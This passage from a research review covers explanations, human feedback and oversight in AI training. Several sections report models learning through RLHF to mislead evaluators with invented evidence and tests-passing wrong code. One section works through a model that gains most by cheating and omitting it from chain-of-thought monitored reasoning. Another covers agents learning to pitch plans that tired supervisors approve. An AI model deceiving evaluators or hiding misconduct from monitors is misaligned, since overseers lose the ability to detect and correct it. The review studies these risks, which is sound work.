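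In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the objection on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after RLHF.

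The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Reward used in training | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses accepted, before and after |
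|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%; 58.5% | 41.0%; 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%; 48.2% | 46.7%; 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%; 45.7% | 29.6%; 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. The programs became harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the version from before training passed 58.3%.

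The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they hadn't become lazier. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, which made the models more accurate and their mistakes far less likely to mislead people. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the experiment used 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and old by 2026 standards, and its evaluators worked under tight time limits.

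Later work shows that training can make models more persuasive when persuasion is the aim. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded models for changing a listener's beliefs and found that even small models became significantly more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 76,977 people and 19 models in which later training and prompting increased political persuasiveness far more than model size did. These results make Wen and colleagues' finding more plausible for current systems, but neither study repeated their test of whether models become persuasive when nobody asks them to.

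Fact-checking may only partly solve the problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people and models as persuaders, and found outright false statements in 51% of the models' conversations and 49% of the people's. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so a check for falsehoods would have flagged nearly all the misleading conversations. However, the judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading, and a model whose training penalised only falsehoods could learn to mislead with true statements instead.

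### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can use another program to flag signs of misconduct in this text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If training also rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning may no longer reveal these things.

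Suppose a coding model succeeds 40% of the time when it works honestly and appears to succeed 90% of the time when it cheats. It gets 1 point for each apparent success, and a grader reads its reasoning and subtracts 1 point whenever it mentions cheating. The average score is then 0.4 for honest work, −0.1 for cheating openly, and 0.9 for cheating without mentioning it. The grader was meant to discourage cheating, but the model scores highest by cheating and leaving it out of its reasoning. Without the grader, the model would still be rewarded for cheating, but it would have no incentive to hide it.

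For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning directly. It stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably a model's reasoning and actions reveal mistakes or unsafe behaviour, and that the company measures this during training and before release.

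The separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders accidentally saw the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The evidence is reassuring about those runs, but it doesn't show that stronger or longer pressure on the reasoning would be harmless.

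Even when graders can't see the reasoning, a reward for the final answer still favours whatever reasoning leads to that answer. In OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at the scale of current leading models did not appear to make them much harder to monitor. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions helped further.

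### When the two practices conflict

Developers can train a language model on explanations without scoring its private reasoning, as long as the two are separate texts. For example, a developer could reward hints written for a reader, as Shu and colleagues did, and leave any private reasoning unscored. XRLHF and PRISM change how a reward model scores responses, so they also leave the reasoning unscored if the reward model receives only the final response.

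A conflict arises when the same text serves as both the model's reasoning and its explanation. If a company shows users the reasoning and trains on their ratings, the training rewards reasoning that users approve of, which creates the incentives that Wen and colleagues studied. The same happens if a grader that should score only the explanation receives the whole transcript. Even if the two texts are kept separate, the same network writes both, so habits learned in the explanation could spread to the reasoning.

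In process supervision, a grader scores a model's reasoning step by step. Supporters argue that rewarding steps people endorse makes the model more likely to reason in ways people can follow, and less likely to reach good-looking answers by bad means. This is most convincing when a grader can check each step, as in a mathematical proof. It is weaker when the grader is looking for bad intentions, because the model can satisfy the grader by not writing them down. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar problem with classifiers, where the explanation technique used in training no longer showed the shortcut but a different technique still did.

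A developer who leaves the reasoning unscored gives up a direct way to correct it. If a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason, a reward based only on the answer will reinforce the bad reason. But a monitor can then compare the reasoning with what the model tells the user. If the model calls an answer a guess in its reasoning but presents it as established fact in its explanation, the monitor can catch the mismatch, unless training has taught the model not to mention guessing in its reasoning either.

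## When explanations make people better or worse teachers

When a language model persuades an evaluator that a wrong answer is right, the evaluator's approval can be used directly in training. Other explanations can also change a teacher's feedback, because the teacher sees the explanation before judging. The effect depends partly on how people teach, and untrained teachers often don't teach the way learning algorithms assume.

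### Teaching a virtual robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie learned by Q-learning. Participants could drag the mouse at any time to send a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object first, the reward was supposed to be about that object, but the algorithm treated every reward as a judgement of the whole situation.

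All but one of the participants succeeded, though many used the rewards in ways the algorithm could not interpret. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, and the researchers said nobody could tell Sophie what to do. Even so, 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded these people meant "use this next".

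Q-learning credits such a reward to the action Sophie has just taken. Suppose she has wrongly put the spoon back on the shelf, and a participant gives the bowl a reward of 1. If all her estimates start at zero, her learning rate of 0.3 raises the value of putting the spoon back to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero, so the participant has taught her to repeat a mistake.

People also gave more praise than criticism, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well. Some said they expected her to learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people gave up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. This habit is risky when an agent treats approval as reward, because frequent praise makes it more likely that the agent can get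 more reward by going in circles than by finishing the task.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on. Participants said they gave more once they realised it was helping. MacGlashan and colleagues' account of feedback predicts a decline as an agent adopts the best actions, but Sophie's teachers may have been responding to her progress, which tended to come in sudden jumps.

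### Showing the teacher when to help

In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) then changed the game to suit these habits by adding a separate way to guide Sophie's next action. They reported significant improvements on several measures. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of a 2008 article by the same researchers, Sophie needed 39% fewer actions. The abstract of a talk at the University of New Mexico (2007) gives figures of 50% fewer actions and 40% fewer failures during training.

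In a later version, Sophie showed her uncertainty by looking at an object before acting on it, and looking for longer when she was less sure. According to MacQuarrie, people who saw this gave more guidance when Sophie was uncertain and less when she was certain. The summary doesn't give the size of this effect.

Sophie's gaze showed people when their help would be most useful, without making them read anything. But it could only reveal uncertainty she had. A cleaning robot that has learned to collect reward by laying rugs may not be uncertain about laying the next one. It would glance at the rug only briefly, and its owner might offer less guidance just when the robot needed correcting.

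Two other changes addressed the bias towards praise. When people could reward Sophie herself, separately from the situation in the kitchen, they gave a more even mix of positive and negative rewards. When Sophie could undo an action they disliked, people could see that she had responded to their criticism. They felt less ignored, and she learned faster.

### Anchoring on the program's answer

An explanation that gives reasons for an answer can also change which answer the teacher thinks is right. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, using a classifier that predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. In active learning, a program chooses which examples to ask a person about, usually the ones it is least sure of.

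Ghai and colleagues analysed the answers of 36 online workers, 12 for each of three versions of the program. In the first, workers only gave the answer. In the second, they saw the program's prediction and said whether it was correct. In the third, they also saw a bar chart of the five facts that counted most towards the prediction. Everyone first practised on 20 cases and could consult income statistics throughout.

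Each person then taught two programs, answering 20 questions for each. The early program had learned from two examples, and the late one from 200 correct answers. Both retrained after every answer.

| | Question only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by the program (early; late) | 13.7 points; 0.1 | 11.7 points; 0.2 | 11.8 points; −0.2 |
| Accuracy of people's answers (early; late) | 66.7%; 54.2% | 62.1%; 58.8% | 63.3%; 55.0% |
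| Answers that matched the program's prediction (early; late) | 55.0%; 47.9% | 58.3%; 55.8% | 62.9%; 60.0% |
| Workload, from 1 to 5 (early; late) | 2.08; 2.25 | 2.71; 2.67 | 3.00; 3.14 |

Explanations made no significant difference to how much the programs learned, but their effect on people's accuracy depended on how well people knew the task. People who had done well in practice were more accurate when they saw an explanation with the prediction than when they saw only the prediction, while people who had done badly were less accurate (p = 0.03 for the difference in effect). The weaker group also agreed more often with wrong predictions (p = 0.05). Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people's judgements stay close to an answer they have already seen.

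Anchoring mainly reduces corrections, which are the answers a learner needs most. Suppose a robot proposes the right action 60% of the time, and its owner, judging alone, would be right about 75% of proposals. If a persuasive reason leads the owner to accept 40% of proposals without thinking, the owner's overall accuracy falls only from 75% to 69%. But the owner now catches just 45% of the robot's mistakes instead of 75%, because they miss every mistake they accept automatically.

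The same explanations helped people judge the program as a whole. Those who saw them rated their trust in the early program at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late one at 2.99. People who only answered questions rated their trust in the early program at 3.14, although it was no better. The explanations made trust follow the program's quality significantly more closely than it did in that group (p = 0.03).

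The study was small, and the researchers tested three personal traits against several outcomes. With so many tests, and with p-values just under 0.05, some of the results could be due to chance. The anchoring result is plausible but needs confirmation from a larger study.

### From classifying to acting

Some of this should carry over to reinforcement learning. An owner who can't tell whether a robot's reason is sound is much like a participant who knew little about incomes. Anchoring could even be more harmful here, because if the owner mistakenly approves of the robot using the rug, it will make fewer trips to the bin, and the owner will have fewer chances to praise them.

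Timing is also harder. The income program waited at least ten seconds for each answer, but a TAMER agent keeps moving and credits each judgement to its recent actions. If the teacher stops to read a bar chart, the agent may credit the late judgement to the wrong action. An agent can avoid this by pausing or by replaying a recording, as EXPAND does.

The numbers themselves don't apply to teaching agents, because each income question had one correct answer that the researchers could look up, while the value of an agent's action depends on what happens afterwards and on what the teacher wants.

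### Checking whether feedback helped

A teacher also has to decide whether a correction worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this in a grid world where an agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. The agent gained 4 points for each blue ball and 2 for each green one, and lost 2 points for each red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

Each participant taught the agent for five rounds.

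1. The participant watched the agent on one board, then went back through its moves and replaced the ones they disagreed with.
2. The system looked at policies similar to the current one, from a set of six that it had trained in advance, and picked the one that agreed most with all the corrections so far.
3. The system compared the old and new policies in one of the ways listed below.
4. The participant kept the old policy or adopted the new one.

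The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. They had randomly assigned participants to four groups:

- 69 people read a notice that the agent had changed, and the system adopted the new policy automatically.
- 62 people watched both policies on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 people watched both on a board chosen at random from a set of 18.
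- 73 people watched both on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The new policies were often worse. In the group that only read a notice, the new policies scored better across the 18 boards in only 65% of comparisons. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected (p = 0.0002). When an update was helpful, the people who saw the board with the largest difference had only a small advantage.

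Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to people tending to assume that their feedback helps. The researchers had warned everyone that updates could make the agent worse, so a warning alone was not enough. But the demonstration may also have misled people. The system had picked each new policy because it agreed with their corrections, and many of those corrections were made on that same board. A policy that was worse overall could therefore easily look better there. People who saw the corrected board were the best at judging performance on that board. When an update helped there, they recognised this 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference.

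Choosing the most revealing board also led to better agents. Final policies in that group averaged 9.77, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for notices alone. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting their agent play. In the group that saw the largest differences, but not in the others, people who relied on their agents had significantly better agents than those who didn't (p = 0.006).

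People did not notice this advantage. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them. People who watched the corrected board rated their demonstrations highest for showing how feedback had changed the agent, even though they were worse at spotting harmful updates.

The p-values for people's choices may be too low. The published test statistics are too large to come from one score per person, so the researchers probably counted each decision separately, even though decisions by the same person are not independent. The 30-percentage-point gap is still large.

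A greater obstacle to using this method at home is that the system needed the true scores to find the most revealing board. A robot that knew its owner's true scores could reject harmful updates by itself. A robot without those scores could look for the situation in which the two policies act most differently, but that difference might not matter to the owner.

Showing people the largest difference can also mislead them. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on an 18th. The update raises the average score by 0.67 points, but the system would show only the board where the score drops. Showing a typical case alongside the extreme one would reduce this risk.

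### Explaining clips before people compare them

*Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) presents software that can add explanations before the teacher gives any feedback. Themis lets researchers train agents from preference comparisons in more than 200 environments. It selects pairs of short stretches of behaviour, such as those on which its three reward networks disagree most, and turns them into video clips. It can then place a visual explanation over or beside each clip. A person picks the better clip or calls the two equal.

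Themis includes three explanation methods. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output, and TracInCP estimates which training examples influenced that output. Researchers can apply such methods to the agent's policy, its estimates of future reward or the reward model.

Chouliaras and colleagues argue that explanations let people give better-informed feedback, but they did not measure how explanations affect the quality of people's choices. In their training tests on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the teachers were programs that ignored the explanations and always chose the clip with the higher true score, so adding explanations only made the experiments take longer. The thousand users who tested the website were scripted bots.

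Researchers could use Themis to run the missing experiment. They could randomly assign people to compare the same clips with or without explanations, then count how often each group picked the clip with the higher true score. The test should include pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly. If an explanation shows people which clip the model favours, anchoring would pull them towards the wrong clip in those pairs.

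### Effort and fatigue

Explanations also take effort to read. In Ghai and colleagues' study, explanations raised reported workload compared with plain questions, but only among people who knew something about AI (p = 0.04). The researchers suggest that these people examined the charts more carefully. Explanations lowered satisfaction only among people who said they disliked effortful thinking. Ghai and colleagues propose starting with a simple explanation and letting people ask for more. This would also suit the scout game, where full explanations took longer to read than brief ones but did not significantly improve teaching.

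A teacher can save more effort by knowing when to stop. The late income program's questions covered its hardest cases, so people answered only 54% to 59% of them correctly, and 20 more answers barely changed the program's accuracy. An explanation showing that the program has matured could spare the teacher those questions. Asking less often may also help. Ghai and colleagues cite a study by Cakmak and colleagues in which a robot's constant questions made people less aware of what was going on.

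Asking for richer feedback also has drawbacks. Chouliaras and colleagues criticise EXPAND as very labour-intensive, and expect the careful thought it requires to make teachers less consistent. Guan and colleagues' three students coped well with the boxes, but each run lasted at most 30 minutes. Ghai and colleagues' participants spent 20 to 40 minutes on the whole study, and Solomon and colleagues' participants spent about 25. None of these experiments tested how well people teach after several hours, when they may be most tempted to accept whatever reason the agent gives.

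### When an explanation is likely to help

These results suggest that an explanation improves teaching when it is faithful and includes something the teacher can act on, and when the teacher knows the task and can respond to the agent. Each condition was unmet in at least one experiment.

The heatmaps for Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents were not faithful enough to show a teacher what needed correcting. But even a faithful explanation can anchor people. The income program's chart showed the actual numbers behind each prediction, and it still led some people towards wrong answers.

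That chart also contained something people could not act on. The program added up a contribution from each fact and a fixed "base chance", which was negative because most people earn less than $80,000. In an invented case, occupation adds 1.0, education 0.5 and working hours 0.3, while the base chance subtracts 2.4. The total is −0.6, which the program converts into a 35% chance of a high income:

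1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 0.35

Several participants were confused when every fact about a person pointed towards a higher income but the prediction was "less than $80,000". The base chance correctly explained the prediction, but it gave participants nothing to correct. Naming a feature can be just as unhelpful if people don't know what is wrong with it. In the 12-person robot arm study, for example, participants moved the cup closer to the laptop.

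Sophie's teachers tried to give feedback that Sophie could not use. Many clicked on particular objects at first but stopped when they noticed that this made no difference. The income program's teachers wrote 258 comments on its explanations, and about 55% of the comments contained usable information. The most common request, made in 81 comments, was to change how much a fact counted, and some people repeated their request across questions. These requests had no effect because the program learned only from the teachers' answers about income.

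A slider for each weight would help, but people may not use it precisely. Their comments typically mentioned a single fact and gave only a direction, such as "marital status should be weighted somewhat less". Ghai and colleagues warn that a program that took such corrections literally could fit a few cases and fail on others. A safer design would treat each correction as a rough hint, show the teacher what changed, and allow another adjustment.

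Knowledge of the task mattered most clearly in the income study, where explanations misled the weaker participants. Solomon and colleagues' participants knew what every ball was worth and had played the game themselves, so a well-chosen demonstration was enough for most of them to recognise a bad update. Ghai and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the explanation. This would keep the explanation from anchoring their answer, but it wouldn't give them knowledge they lack. The owner of a household robot may know exactly how much noise is too much but have no idea how the robot should grip a plug, and so can do little more than trust the robot's explanation of its grip.

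## What a trusted collaborator would require

An owner who doesn't know how to grip a plug has to decide how much to trust a robot that does. This trust involves four separate properties: the robot shares the owner's priorities, the owner can predict what it will do, the owner's reliance on it rises and falls with how well it performs (called calibrated trust), and the owner can still stop or correct it.

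Each property can hold while the other three fail. Imagine four owners of coffee robots.

- Ana's robot weighs speed against distance from the laptop exactly as she would. But its routes look random to her, so she never uses it, and it has no stop button.
- Ben's robot always carries the cup straight over the laptop. He knows it will, wishes it wouldn't and can't stop it, yet he keeps handing it full cups because he wrongly believes it never spills.
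- Carla has kept a tally and knows that her robot delivers 95% of mugs safely but only half of glasses, so she gives it only mugs. She can't guess its route, dislikes its haste and can't call it back.
- Dev's robot stops whenever he presses a button. It is hasty and erratic, and he trusts it far more than its record justifies.

### Does matching priorities raise trust?

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) asked students to search 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and a software adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending the robot took about 15 seconds. Students who went in without it lost five points of health if a gunman was inside. The student made the final choice, then rated their trust in the adviser.

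The adviser scored each option by

reward = −w · (health lost) − (1 − w) · (time lost)

where w is the value weight on health. Unlike in the scout game, nobody assigned the students a weight, so each brought their own. Every student completed three missions, each with a different version of the adviser. One version kept its own weight and assumed that the student shared it. Another learned the student's weight but used it only to predict their trust and choices. The adaptive version adopted the learned weight as its own.

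To learn the weight, the adviser had to allow for students who followed its advice simply because they trusted it. If t is the student's trust, from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that they would have chosen the recommended option anyway, then

P(student follows the advice) = t + (1 − t)q

Suppose the adviser considers it equally likely that a student favours health or time. Without advice, a student who favours health would send the robot with probability 0.9, and one who favours time would send it with probability 0.2. The adviser recommends the robot, and the student agrees. If the student's trust is 0.2, the probability that they favour health rises from 50% to 72%. If their trust is 0.8, it rises only to 54%. If the student refuses, the probability falls to 11% at either level of trust. An adviser therefore learns little when people who trust it agree with its recommendation.

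Bhat and Shi ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 30 students, the adviser started from an estimate based on earlier participants. In the second, with 24 students, it started with no information about what people wanted. The table compares the adviser that kept its own weight with the adaptive one.

| Measure | Good initial estimate: fixed; adaptive | No initial estimate: fixed; adaptive |
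|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73; 0.72 | 0.42; 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0; 36.0 | 28.2; 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the adviser (1 to 7) | 4.34; 3.70 | 2.16; 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9; 39.0 | 38.2; 31.1 |
| Team performance | 61.5; 55.8 | 45.9; 51.6 |

Adapting to each student clearly raised trust when the adviser lacked a good initial estimate of their priorities (p < 0.001). When it had one, adapting made no significant difference to trust, and students were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. The null result is about adapting to each person, not about matching their priorities. The earlier participants came from the same population, so every version of the adviser in this comparison began with a weight that suited most of the students.

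The adaptive adviser's gain in the second run may be partly due to a weak baseline, a fixed adviser that gave health and time equal weight. In a simulation of the same task, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that an adviser with equal weights always did better by its own measure if the person went in unprotected. If the fixed adviser in the second run behaved similarly, students who cared about health were comparing the adaptive adviser with one that told them to go in unprotected, even though 23 of the 40 sites held gunmen.

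Team performance, which combined the remaining health and time using each student's stated preferences, did not differ significantly in either run. The students already had the drone's reading and the search times, so they could choose well without advice. In the second run, the adaptive adviser made the work feel easier and more successful without measurably improving team performance.

The 2024 paper reports on the same 24 students, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in 12 engineering students, but those students may have been among the 24.

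### When matching is not enough

The simulation also varied how common threats were. Simulated people trusted even advisers whose priorities differed from their own when threats were rare, but not when threats were common. This fits the scout game, in which serious harm was unlikely and trust did not differ between the groups.

Identical priorities did not guarantee trust either. Suppose that a person and an adviser both put a weight of 0.95 on health and 0.05 on time, and that the chance of a gunman is 30%. In the simulation, an injury reduces health by 10 points and sending the robot reduces the time score by 10 points. Going in unprotected has an expected loss of 0.95 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.85, while sending the robot has a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the adviser is right to recommend the robot. But 70% of the sites are empty, and there the person sees that the robot wasted time. The simulated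 people judged advice by what happened rather than by what was likely to happen, so they lost trust in an adviser that shared their priorities. An explanation of the risk might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

### Knowing when to take over

A person who supervises an agent has to predict where it will fail. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) model this in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, using an agent that has finished training. A person can take over at any moment for a fixed number of steps, at a cost c that represents the effort and the lost benefit of automation. Roughly, a takeover is worthwhile if the person's actions would gain more than c.

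A driver supervising a self-driving car needs to know where the car is weak as well as how good it is overall. Suppose the car spends a quarter of its time in the left lane, where it drives badly. Taking over gains 5 points there and 0.5 points in any other lane, for an average of about 1.6. If each takeover carries a 2-point penalty, a driver who knows only the average will never take over, and will miss a net gain of 3 points whenever the car is in the left lane. With a 1-point penalty, the same driver will always take over, and will lose half a point each time the car is in another lane.

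Menkes and colleagues try to teach this by showing the person a few clips of the agent's behaviour before supervision starts. In a test with people, they tried one way of choosing the clips.

1. The system records the agent many times and picks a candidate set of clips.
2. It trains a simple classifier to imitate the agent, using only those clips.
3. It scores the set by the average of log P(agent's action | state) on recordings that the classifier has not seen. A classifier that gave every correct action a probability of 0.8 would score −0.22, and one that gave them 0.5 would score −0.69.
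4. A genetic algorithm mixes clips from the best sets, adds new sets and repeats the process.

The classifier substitutes for a human viewer, on the assumption that if clips help a program predict the agent, they will also help a person do so.

The researchers then built a simulated car that drove well in three lanes but only accelerated, or only braked, in the leftmost one. They showed 160 participants five clips with either high or low scores. For each of ten questions, participants then saw two paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take over. Five questions had a correct answer, and people who had seen the high-scoring clips did better on these (p = 0.02).

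This shows that the choice of clips matters. It doesn't show that good clips are better than none, because every participant saw clips. It also doesn't show that clips help people take over the right number of times, because participants had to pick exactly one scene per question and so couldn't intervene too often or too rarely. There was also no penalty for taking over.

The score can also miss dangerous faults because it averages over everything the agent does. A fault that appears in 1% of situations hardly affects it, however serious the fault is. Menkes and colleagues make a related point with the example of a car that changes lanes needlessly on an empty road. A summary could describe this common behaviour accurately without helping anyone decide when to intervene. Showing clips of rare accidents has a drawback too, since people in a pilot study who had seen a collision tended to pick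 out the agent by its collisions and ignore its speed and lane changes.

### Learning from a robot's mistakes

Watching clips is passive, and schoolteachers often get better results by asking pupils to find and correct an error. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), a thesis that appeared online in August 2026, applied this idea to robots. Participants learned the policies of two robots in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that delivered a package and was penalised for driving through mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later moves. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that participants couldn't guess their value.

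Everyone watched the same demonstrations, then practised in one of three ways. The control group predicted the robot's path in a new layout. The self-explanation group did the same and explained their prediction. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the right one. The wrong paths came from common mistakes in an earlier study, such as underestimating the penalty for mud and sending the taxi through it. Anyone who answered incorrectly saw the correct path beside their own.

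Of the 39 people who took the first test, 30 returned for a second 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots, how much they remembered, how much they felt they had learned or how taxing they found the task. The thesis's abstract nevertheless reports better retention. The average number of correct predictions rose between the tests in the two groups that gave explanations and fell in the control group, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group did not return, so the trend may also partly reflect who came back. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

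The participants' written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, such as whether a detour was worth the distance. These 15 generally predicted the robots' behavior better than people who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. This suggests that people predict a robot best when they try to infer its reward function, though better learners may just be more likely to reason this way.

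### The idealised person

Many methods for learning from people depend on assumptions about how people behave. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* (2024), considers these assumptions oversimplified and argues that interactive robots have stayed in laboratories partly because researchers treat the person as an oracle. Real people describe their own decisions inaccurately, and experts may not think in rules they could state. Commercial pilots flew the same task so differently that researchers found it more practical to train a separate policy for each than to combine their data.

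People also change as they teach. Gombolay cites one study in which people got worse at teaching when they could only watch the robot's attempts, and another in which they judged their own competence by what they thought the robot believed about them. Some people blame themselves when the robot fails, while Solomon and colleagues found that others tend to assume their feedback has helped.

In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote-controlling robots corrected simulated robots in three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Their actions had a higher estimated value for the task than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. By this measure, someone who moved the arm carefully because they disliked sudden movements would have made a mistake.

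One reply to Gombolay is that designers can model people's imperfections, and he describes several methods that do so. MIND MELD learns how a particular person's corrections go wrong, such as steering too late or too far, and adjusts them before the robot learns from them. A later version also tells the person how to improve. Another method, SSRR, learns from poor demonstrations by imitating the person, adding more and more random noise to make the behaviour worse, and learning how quality falls as noise rises. It then extends this trend in the other direction to estimate what behaviour better than the person's would look like.

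These methods address part of the criticism by replacing the oracle with a person who errs in a known way, but they still need a standard for telling errors from preferences. If a driver always steers wide around parked cars, a program could mistake this for oversteering and correct it, when the driver wants to leave room for a door to open. Asking the driver why could settle the matter, if the driver knows the reason.

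### Losing the ability to oversee

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising capable agents erodes the skills supervision requires, so even a competent supervisor may become less competent over time. They extend a 1983 argument by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators lose skill and awareness as machines take over more of the work, and so are least prepared when a machine fails.

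Their argument concerns software agents that ask the user for permission during long tasks. The user has to follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and most requests are harmless, so approving them becomes a habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and becomes worse at spotting errors. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce plans that a tired person will accept, such as short, confident ones, which make careful checking even less likely.

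Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, do some of the work without its help, and take turns supervising. Employers could plant known errors in the agent's output. If a supervisor misses 6 of 20 planted errors, perhaps 30% of similar real errors are getting through. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results.

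They also answer three objections. One is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. This explains why supervision is difficult, but it doesn't show whether skill keeps declining after months of it. The paper contains no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from essay writing and from programmers' accounts of their own work. Its claim about long-term decline is plausible, but studies of people who supervise agents have yet to establish it.

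Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records are necessary, but doubt others' claim that these will solve the problem, because people need attention and judgement to use them and no interface can prevent fatigue from a long session.

The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. The researchers reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that an agent flexible enough to serve users with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. Developers would also need to establish that an agent was aligned before removing its supervisors, which depends partly on human judgement.

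### Whose priorities count

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that robots may have to balance several people's values, and that some people may deliberately mislead a robot. They list this as an open problem and do not propose a rule.

Adding up everyone's learned rewards is unfair because the result depends on the scale of each person's scores. Suppose the two owners from the earlier cleaning example share a robot. The owner who hates noise scores the thorough plan at 0 and the quiet plan at 20. The other scores them at 32 and 28, so the quiet plan wins 48 to 32. If the second owner's scores were ten times as large, at 320 and 280, that owner would still prefer the thorough plan, but it would now win 320 to 300.

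Preference comparisons can't show which scale is right. In the Bradley-Terry model, larger differences in reward mean that a person chooses more consistently, which is not the same as caring more. A robot that added up such rewards would give the most influence to the owner who answered its questions most consistently.

Gombolay describes a method called MSRD that avoids the problem in some cases. It separates the goal that all demonstrators share from each person's own style, so the robot can serve each person differently. This would suit a robot that plays table tennis with one person at a time, but it would not help two people who share a floor. The robot can learn from feedback what each of them wants, but somebody still has to choose a rule for both, such as taking turns or letting either of them veto serious harm.

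### When priorities change

Most methods in this field treat the weight a person gives each value as fixed, so the more evidence a robot has gathered, the more it takes to change its estimate. Suppose a robot is estimating whether its owner minds noise, and each choice the owner makes is three times as likely under one answer as under the other. If the robot is 99% sure the owner minds noise, it needs five contrary choices before it considers the opposite more likely. If it is 99.99% sure, it needs nine.

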